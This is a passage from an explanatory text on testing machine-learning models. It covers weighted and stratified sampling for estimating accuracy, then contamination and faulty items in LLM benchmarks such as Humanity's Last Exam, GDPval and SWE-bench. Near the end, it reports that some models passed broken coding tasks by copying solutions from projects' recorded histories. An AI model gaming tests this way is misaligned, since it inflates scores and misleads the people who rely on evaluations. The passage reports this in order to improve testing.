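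Weights could not have corrected this estimate. A tester who takes only the inputs with the highest DeepGini scores gives the others no chance of selection, so the sample contains no information about them. To use weights, the tester has to draw inputs at random, giving each a known, nonzero chance of selection.

 

DeepEST, the method by Guerriero and colleagues described earlier, does draw inputs this way and corrects for it. In the first setting it found 38 errors in 125 inputs (30.4%), 25.3 points above the true error rate. Zhang and colleagues report that it misjudged accuracy by 25.57 points, which is close to that gap, so they seem to have left out the correction. They conclude that methods designed for estimating accuracy could not outperform random choice, but this is not a fair test of DeepEST as designed.

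The figure of 0.75 points for random choice somewhat understates its error. A single random sample of 50 to 200 digits would miss the true accuracy by about 1.7 points on average. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs of each random method, which may explain the difference.

Neuron coverage found fewer errors than random choice in the first setting and on average over all classification settings. On digits that included adversarial images, where the network was right only half the time, neuron coverage found 1.75 errors and random choice found 61.25. This agrees with Li, Ma and colleagues' doubts. For steering angles, however, neuron coverage was the best method on average, finding 66.1 errors compared with 38.3 for random choice. (An error here is a steering angle off by more than a threshold, and the figures are averages over 11 thresholds from 0° to 25°.) A tester therefore can't assume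 that a signal's record on one kind of task will hold for another.

Many errors may also have only a few causes. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors into clusters and checked on a sample whether each cluster had its own cause. After they retrained a digit classifier on most of one cluster, its accuracy rose by 67 points on the rest of that cluster but by only 21 points on other clusters. For one classifier of film reviews, DSA found 123 errors in just two clusters, while random selection found about 21 errors in four clusters, which would teach the developers more. These counts should be treated with some caution, because the paper lists 4.25 clusters for 0.25 errors in one malware setting, which is impossible.

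### Results with weighted estimates

Asgari and colleagues did use weights. They tested 17 language models that other developers had fine-tuned for one of three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), finding security vulnerabilities, and recognising code that its authors had marked as needing improvement. They combined 12 sampling methods with seven signals, added simple random sampling, and repeated every combination 30 times. The table shows selected results for 200 labels. The estimation error is the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true accuracy, so 0.025 means 2.5 percentage points.

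| Method and signal | Clones: failures found | Clones: estimation error | Vulnerabilities: failures found | Vulnerabilities: estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 40.61 | 0.025 | 77.04 | 0.034 |
| RHC-Sampling, DSA | 96.75 | 0.094 | 68.46 | 0.167 |
| DeepEST, DeepGini | 71.34 | 0.056 | 95.24 | 0.084 |
| KCenterHT, confidence | 41.73 | 0.019 | 75.70 | 0.031 |
| PPS-systematic, DSA | 57.53 | 0.019 | 81.78 | 0.115 |
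| PPS-systematic, DeepGini | 57.52 | 0.349 | 90.34 | 0.083 |
| Balanced PPS, DeepGini | 57.43 | 0.063 | 87.96 | 0.067 |

RHC-Sampling, which favours inputs with high scores, found the most failures in clone detection when it used DSA. About 48% of the inputs it chose were failures, compared with 20% in a random sample, so an unweighted estimate would have put accuracy about 28 percentage points too low. Weighting reduced the error to 9.4 points, still almost four times the error of random sampling.

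KCenterHT divides the inputs into strata that span the whole range of scores, then samples at random within each stratum. KCenterHT and a similar method, D²Strat, gave the best accuracy estimates overall, but they found hardly any more failures than random sampling. Asgari and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the tester's goal.

The two goals don't always conflict. In clone detection, PPS-systematic sampling, which selects each input with probability proportional to its score, found about 40% more failures than random sampling when the score was DSA, and it also estimated accuracy better. In vulnerability detection, the same combination found only about 6% more failures, and its estimation error was more than three times that of random sampling. RHC-Sampling with DSA found fewer failures than random sampling on that task. Weighted sampling can serve both goals only if the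 score is related to failure, and DSA was much less useful for vulnerabilities than for clones.

Confidence and margin (the gap between the two highest probabilities) were the most reliable signals for finding failures across the three tasks. Signals based on activations, especially LSA, did better for estimating accuracy. All these signals require running the model on the whole pool first. This typically took about two and a half minutes per 1,000 inputs, which is little time compared with what a security expert would need to check each label.

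### A worked example with 400 labels

The simplest way to both estimate accuracy and find failures is to sort inputs into strata, sample each stratum at a different rate, and weight each stratum's results by its share of inputs in use. Suppose the training data covers 90% of inputs in use, and the model gets 2% of these wrong and 20% of the uncovered inputs wrong. The true error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038, or 3.8%.

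Let W be a stratum's share of use, n the number of labels it gets and p̂ the error rate measured in it. With a subscript h for each stratum, the weighted estimate and its standard error are

p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ and SE = √(Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ).

A tester with 400 labels could divide them in proportion to use, with 360 for covered inputs and 40 for uncovered ones. The expected number of failures is 360 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.20 = 15.2, and the standard error is

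√(0.81 × 0.0196 / 360 + 0.01 × 0.16 / 40) = 0.0092, or 0.92 percentage points.

If the tester gives each group 200 labels instead, the expected number of failures is 4 + 40 = 44. The raw error rate is 44/400, or 11%, nearly three times the true rate. To correct it, the tester weights each covered input by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each uncovered input by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted rate is (4 × 1.8 + 40 × 0.2)/400 = 3.8%, and its standard error is 0.93 points.

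The tester has found almost three times as many failures and lost practically no precision in the overall estimate. The standard error of the estimated error rate for uncovered inputs has also fallen, from 6.3 to 2.8 points. With 40 labels, a tester would have trouble telling a true rate of 20% from one of 10% or 30%.

Some splits improve the overall estimate as well. With the 360/40 split, moving one label from the covered to the uncovered group lowers the variance (the square of the standard error) by about eight times as much as it raises it. Further moves help less and less, and the gain ends when the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to

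Wₕ √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)).

This rule is called Neyman allocation. Here the two values are 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126 and 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.040, so the best split of 400 labels is about 304 to 96.

| Covered / uncovered labels | Expected failures | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, uncovered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 / 40 | 15 | 0.92 points | 6.3 points |
| 304 / 96 | 25 | 0.83 points | 4.1 points |
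| 200 / 200 | 44 | 0.93 points | 2.8 points |
| 40 / 360 | 73 | 2.00 points | 2.1 points |

A tester who mainly needs an accuracy estimate would choose the second row, and one who also wants to compare gaps in the training data would probably choose the third. The last row yields 29 more failures than the third but more than doubles the standard error of the overall estimate.

The weights also help developers decide what to repair. In the 200/200 test, 40 of the 44 failures are on uncovered inputs, but after weighting, these inputs account for only 2.0 percentage points of the 3.8% error rate. Covered inputs account for the other 1.8, so a developer who fixed only the uncovered failures would leave almost half the errors that users encounter.

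### When the weights become unstable

When a stratum has few labels but a large share of use, each of its inputs has a large weight, so a single failure can change the estimate considerably. In the 40/360 split, each covered input has a weight of 9, and there is a 45% chance that none of the 40 fails. If the uncovered group shows its expected error rate, the estimate is 2.0% with no covered failures, 4.25% with one, and 6.5% with two. With no covered failures, the usual formula, with measured rates in place of the true ones, gives the covered group a standard error of zero, so the estimate looks far more precise than it is.

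Methods that assign every input its own chance of selection can have much larger weights. PPS-systematic sampling estimates the error rate with the Horvitz–Thompson formula,

p̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the size of the pool, yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the input's chance of selection. Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs has an average DeepGini score of 0.1, and the tester draws 200. An input on which the model is 99.9% confident has a score of about 0.002, so its chance of selection is 200 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0004. If the tester happens to draw it and the model is wrong, it counts as 2,500 failures and adds 25 points to the estimated error rate.

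If the pool contains 50 such confident mistakes, they account for 0.5 points of the true error rate. About 98% of samples include none of them and so miss those 0.5 points, while most of the rest overestimate by nearly 25 points. The estimate is right on average across many samples, but a tester draws only one. Very small scores may explain the error of 0.349 in clone detection.

Balanced PPS sampling draws its inputs in the same way but divides by the sum of the weights instead of the size of the pool:

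p̂ = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ).

This Hájek estimator has a small bias, but its estimates cannot exceed 100%, and it reduced the error in clone detection from 0.349 to 0.063. The tester can also prevent extreme weights by drawing half the sample at random from the whole pool. Every input in the example then has at least a 1% chance of selection, so no failure can count as more than 100 failures, or one percentage point. DeepEST includes a random component of this kind.

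### When the tester misjudges the strata

As with the night images earlier, a wrong assumption about how often each kind of input occurs in use biases the estimated error rate. If uncovered inputs make up 20% of use, the true error rate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 5.6%, but a tester who assumes 10% will report about 3.8%.

The tester can usually measure the shares without labels, by sorting inputs by their metadata. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs from use, the standard error of the 10% share is about 0.95 percentage points. Since the two groups' error rates differ by 18 points, this adds only 0.17 points of uncertainty to the estimate of the overall error rate. If the correct answer is one of the factors, measuring the shares does require labels.

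Wrong guesses about the error rates do less harm, because they make the split inefficient but don't bias the weighted estimate. Suppose the model handles uncovered inputs as well as covered ones and gets 2% of each wrong. The tester will then find about eight failures with any split. The standard error is 0.70 percentage points with the 360/40 split and 0.90 with the 200/200 split, so choosing the 200/200 split in effect wastes about 156 of the 400 labels.

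A tester who has no idea of the error rates can start with a small trial and decide on the remaining labels afterwards. Gradient-based sampling, one of the methods that Asgari and colleagues tested, does this one label at a time. It takes the next input from the stratum with the largest value of

Wₕ² V̂ₕ / (nₕ + 1)²,

where V̂ₕ is the variance of the results so far. In clone detection with DSA, it found 46.64 failures with an error of 0.019, so it did slightly better than random sampling on both counts. Another adaptive method, MCUCB, sends more labels to strata where failures are common or their rate is still uncertain. On code marked as needing improvement, it found 126.21 failures with DSA, compared with 79.77 for random sampling, and its estimation error was only slightly higher, at 0.040 compared with 0.034.

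Such rules need to reserve a minimum number of labels for each stratum, because an early sample may contain no failures by chance. If the tester begins with 50 covered inputs, there is a 36% chance that none fails. The measured variance for covered inputs is then zero, and gradient-based sampling applied literally would assign all the remaining labels to uncovered inputs. The final estimate would be about 2%, because it would miss every error on covered inputs.

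The tester also has to choose inputs at random within each stratum. Suppose the uncovered inputs in the example consist of two missing pairings. One makes up 6% of use and has an error rate of 10%, and the other makes up 4% and has an error rate of 35%, so their combined error rate is the 20% assumed so far. If the tester takes all 200 uncovered inputs from the second pairing because it produces more failures, the weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 5.3%. The calculated standard error would still be about 0.95 percentage points, so the tester could not detect the mistake from the result. Treating the two pairings as separate strata would correct it, as long as the tester also labels some inputs from the first.

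## Test sets for large language models

A tester can describe airfield images with a few factors and check which combinations the training set contains. This is much harder for a large language model, because its developer trains it on a large part of the public web and usually doesn't disclose which part. Simple coverage is also of little use at that scale. Suppose the factors are a question's subject and language. A web-sized corpus probably contains nearly every pairing at least once, so coverage will be close to 100% even if the model handles many pairings badly. If the tester treats the exact wording as the input instead, almost no new question is covered.

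The intended operating conditions are hard to list too. The agency that buys search drones knows where they will fly and roughly what operators will say to them, but the developer of a general chatbot has no such list, and users' habits change. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. A test set matching the earlier mix would have been out of date by the end of that year.

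Outside testers of a closed model have, at best, black-box knowledge of its training data. That data may contain the test questions and their answers, a form of train-test leakage called contamination.

### Substitutes for seeing the training data

If the training text or a similar corpus is public, the simplest check is to search it for the test items. The tester breaks each item into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and flags the item if many of the runs appear in the corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed index that makes such searches practical for huge web crawls, and reports contamination of up to 40% for SQuAD, a widely used set of reading questions. A match shows that the text was available for training, but not that a particular model trained on it. The search also misses reworded items. A sum about a baker's 24 loaves and the same sum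 about a florist's 24 roses may share no run of 13 words, although the answer to one is also the answer to the other.

A tester without access to any corpus can use tasks written after the model's training data ends. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of that year's US mathematical olympiad soon after the problems were released. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and every other model less than 5%. Similar models were doing well on contests that require only a final number. Memorised answers to older contests explain at most part of this difference, because the olympiad also requires full proofs. New tasks can also repeat old ideas, and they stop being new when the next model's training data includes them.

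Testers can rewrite known items instead of waiting for new ones. They change a problem so that a memorised answer is wrong, then compare a model's scores on the two versions. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues altered difficult problems from a standard mathematics benchmark so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Such a drop can mean that the models had memorised the original solutions or that the new versions are harder. A control group, such as people who have seen neither version, would help to tell these explanations apart.

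Statistical tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to text to check whether it was trained on that text. One test compares the order of the questions in a published benchmark file with random orders. If the model has never seen the file, the published order should be no more probable than any other, and the chance that it gets a higher probability than all of 99 random orders is 1 in 100. The test fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training, and it needs probabilities that many closed models don't provide.

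Tests of whether a single item was in the training data are weaker. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the most powerful methods, which compares a model with others trained with and without the item. In practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A tester could not safely use such a result to decide which questions to discard.

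Testers can also ask a model for the answer directly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes trying this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task gives the model a bug report from a public Python project and the code from before the fix. The model passes if its fix passes tests that it cannot see. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to try to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal the original fix or other details. Another model checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in its questions.

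All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the task's identification number. OpenAI gives examples but no rate, so the result doesn't show how many of the 500 tasks the models had memorised. A model that fails to recite an answer may still have been trained on it.

### Facts that are common or rare in the training data

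With an open corpus, a tester can also count how often a fact appears and see whether models know common facts better than rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Rare facts might be harder for some other reason, so the researchers also trained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents and found that its accuracy on the affected questions fell.

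How often a term appears in the training data can affect a model's accuracy even when a simple rule gives the answer. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested open models on tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth.

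These models are several years old, and current ones are much better at arithmetic and can often look facts up. The method is still useful to an outside tester, because a fact that is rare in an open web corpus is probably rare in a closed one too. The tester can sort factual questions into bands by how often the relevant fact appears in the open corpus and report accuracy for each band, as with the bands of distance described earlier. The rarest band would be a challenging test set that doesn't depend on any particular model's failures.

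### Questions that models had failed

Most developers of hard benchmarks select questions more directly, by running current models on candidate questions and keeping the ones the models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote questions, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes. Before submission, each question was run on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 qualifying questions. After two rounds of expert review, the organisers published 2,500 and kept a separate private set to check for overfitting.

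At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, o1 8.0% and o3-mini, tested only on the questions without images, 13.4%. Phan and colleagues point out that the scores are low partly by design. The models used in the filter would have scored low even if they were good at the subject. Suppose models A and B each know the answers to 20% of the candidate questions, independently of each other. If the developers remove every question that A gets right, A scores 0% on the rest and B still scores 20%. Since o1 was part of the filter and o3-mini was not, the filter may explain some of the gap between them.

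The filter is also imperfect, because models answer inconsistently. A question that a model gets right 30% of the time has a 70% chance of staying in the test after a single check. Phan and colleagues left such questions in and advise against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

A score on Humanity's Last Exam can support a claim that one model answers difficult academic questions better than another, or better than last year's models did. It can't show how often a model fails its users, because they rarely ask questions like the exam's, such as one about the tendons in a hummingbird's tail. Phan and colleagues add that a high score alone would not demonstrate the ability to do independent research.

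### Tasks from work and everyday life

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) started from the conditions of use instead. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital, with tasks weighted by importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, including editors, social workers and estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 30 tasks per occupation, 1,320 in all. They matched each task to an official US list of what people in that occupation do, which served as the description of the operating conditions.

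A typical task takes an expert seven hours. Other experts compared the model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, on a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the professional or better in 47.6% of comparisons. In later results, the top model reached about 74%. Two human graders agree only 71% of the time, so the score depends a good deal on who grades the work.

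GDPval is a much better guide to ordinary work than a set of questions that models had failed, but its score is not an estimate of how much work a model can do. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, however many people it employs, so the results would first need to be weighted by employment. Five tasks are also very few for judging a single occupation. If the comparisons on each task mostly agree, the standard error of an occupation's score can be as high as 22 percentage points.

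Patwardhan and colleagues also left out physical work and tasks that involve confidential personal data, specialist software or talking to other people. The instructions contain all the necessary context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. When the researchers removed some of the context, the models did worse.

Later versions use other scales. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* gives each model an Elo rating, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, nine points ahead of second place. On the usual Elo scale, Opus would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's model and about 51% with the second-place model. These ratings compare models with each other and can't be converted into OpenAI's percentages. For OpenAI's internal successor, GDPval v2, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*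 (2026) reports only that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor.

Most use of ChatGPT is unrelated to work, as noted above, so OpenAI also built a test of everyday tasks. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, the company started with official surveys of how people spend their time, then asked roughly 4,000 people what they would like help with. About 100 users wrote the tasks and the rules for marking them. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 80%. These tasks represent what people say they want from an assistant, which may differ from what they ask it to do.

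A developer with access to users' conversations can sample from them directly if privacy rules permit. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) took the 1,024 tasks in *WildBench* from more than a million logged conversations with chatbots. They chose challenging tasks, so the set shows how models handle hard requests from real users, but not how often models fail on all requests. Even a random sample of the logs would leave out requests people don't make because they expect the model to fail.

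Some developers reject the aim of covering the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that AI will earn most of its early revenue in a few fields where the best models are especially valuable, such as chip design and finance, and that choosing tasks by share of GDP is therefore a mistake. Their benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance, and the best model scores 12% on it. An investor may well prefer this choice, but a government office that wants to know whether a model can do its work would learn little from the benchmark.

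### Faulty items among the failures

A test item can be faulty because its official answer is mistaken, its wording is ambiguous, or its marking is too strict. Even capable models usually fail such items, so selecting the items that models fail also selects faulty ones. For example, if 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty and a model fails all of them, a test set made up of every question it failed will include all 50.

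| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Failures on sound questions | Failures on faulty questions | Share of failures due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

The same arithmetic applies to Humanity's Last Exam. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had contained a mistake that made the models fail, those 3,500 attempts would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent for review. The real figure is unknown, and some attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question. The reviewers could not have caught every mistake, because they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

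OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks (82 tasks). In 49, the tests required details of the solution that the task description doesn't require. In 26, the tests checked for functions that aren't in the description, and seven tasks had other faults. For example, one task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests check for a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

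If the other 418 tasks are sound and the 82 can't be solved legitimately, the highest legitimate score is 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included information from the software's release notes, which mention a parameter that the tests require but the task description omits. Contamination can therefore hide a faulty task by letting the model pass it.

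OpenAI did not examine the other 362 tasks, so the audit doesn't show how much more common faults are among failed tasks than among solved ones. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because a model passes those tests and the task is then counted as solved.

OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic check of the 731 public tasks flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the whole set), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The estimates are closer than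 they look, because OpenAI's also includes tasks with tests that are too lenient, which the engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the set.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Lenient tests probably account for some of these passes, and others may have come from copying. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models took solutions from the projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

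Physics benchmarks have the same problem as programming benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked answers to six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all six benchmarks. Faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the apparent model errors they examined. On two of the six, mistakes in automatic marking were the larger problem. Leading models did well on all six once the experts had allowed for the faults, although the corrected scores for four of the benchmarks cover fewer questions than the original scores.

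### Correcting a hard test set

Defenders of hard benchmarks can reply that people can find and repair the faults. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and its official answer, several models attempted it eight times, and a further group of experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections that kept the question's original purpose, and the experts chose between the corrections or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in a separate group marked as uncertain.

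The next table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or official answer had changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
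| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

These figures also allow an estimate of the share of questions that were changed. Gemini gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the changed questions. If its score on the others stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the total (7.8 / 29.9). The results for most other models lead to nearly the same estimate. Phan and colleagues had earlier estimated from their own audits that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. In a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, they found a rate of 18% after discussion among several reviewers and 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement.

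The corrections raised every score but did not change the order of the seven models in the full results. On the changed questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from behind Gemini and Claude to ahead of both.

Some of the gain may come from the method of correction. The experts saw the models' attempts, and models also suggested repairs. If an expert followed the models in a doubtful case, the corrected answer would be closer to the models' usual answers, which would raise the models' scores even if the original answer had been right. Having experts work without seeing any model's answer would avoid this.

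Correction can also miss faults. SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected version of an earlier set. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. The faults in at least 82 of those were found only after models could solve most of the rest. A similar correction to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, dealt with errors in 42% of them (Epoch AI, 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

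### How a hard test set ages

The models of late 2024 failed the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The questions are still difficult for later models, but the best score rose from 13.4% at launch to about 40% in the tests by Zhai and colleagues, before any corrections. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) measured 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed, but 62.7% with the foundation's own standard software.

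Once models have nearly solved a test set, it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. The corrected top tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points, and two models that each fail one problem get the same score even if one is far more capable. The remaining failures are also increasingly likely to come from faults in the test, as the table above shows. A developer who tries to raise the score from 95% to 99% may mostly be teaching the model to guess what faulty tests require.

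Test sets also become contaminated as they age. Once the questions are public, people discuss them online and copies of the answers spread, so each new model is more likely to have trained on them. Keeping questions private delays this. OpenAI published only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam now has a second private set.

Test sets built from real work also become less useful over time, though in a different way. As models overtake the human professionals in GDPval, the models' win rate will approach 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with the output of ever stronger models, so that the comparison never reaches a limit. The score would then show which model is better, but no longer whether either matches a professional.

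Developers can renew a challenging set by again selecting questions that current models fail. This also selects faulty questions, which make up a larger share each time because better models fail fewer sound ones. Each renewal therefore needs more careful checking than the last. Phan and colleagues plan a version called HLE-Rolling, with regular corrections and new questions. To compare a 2027 model with a 2025 one on such a set, a tester would have to run both on the same version.
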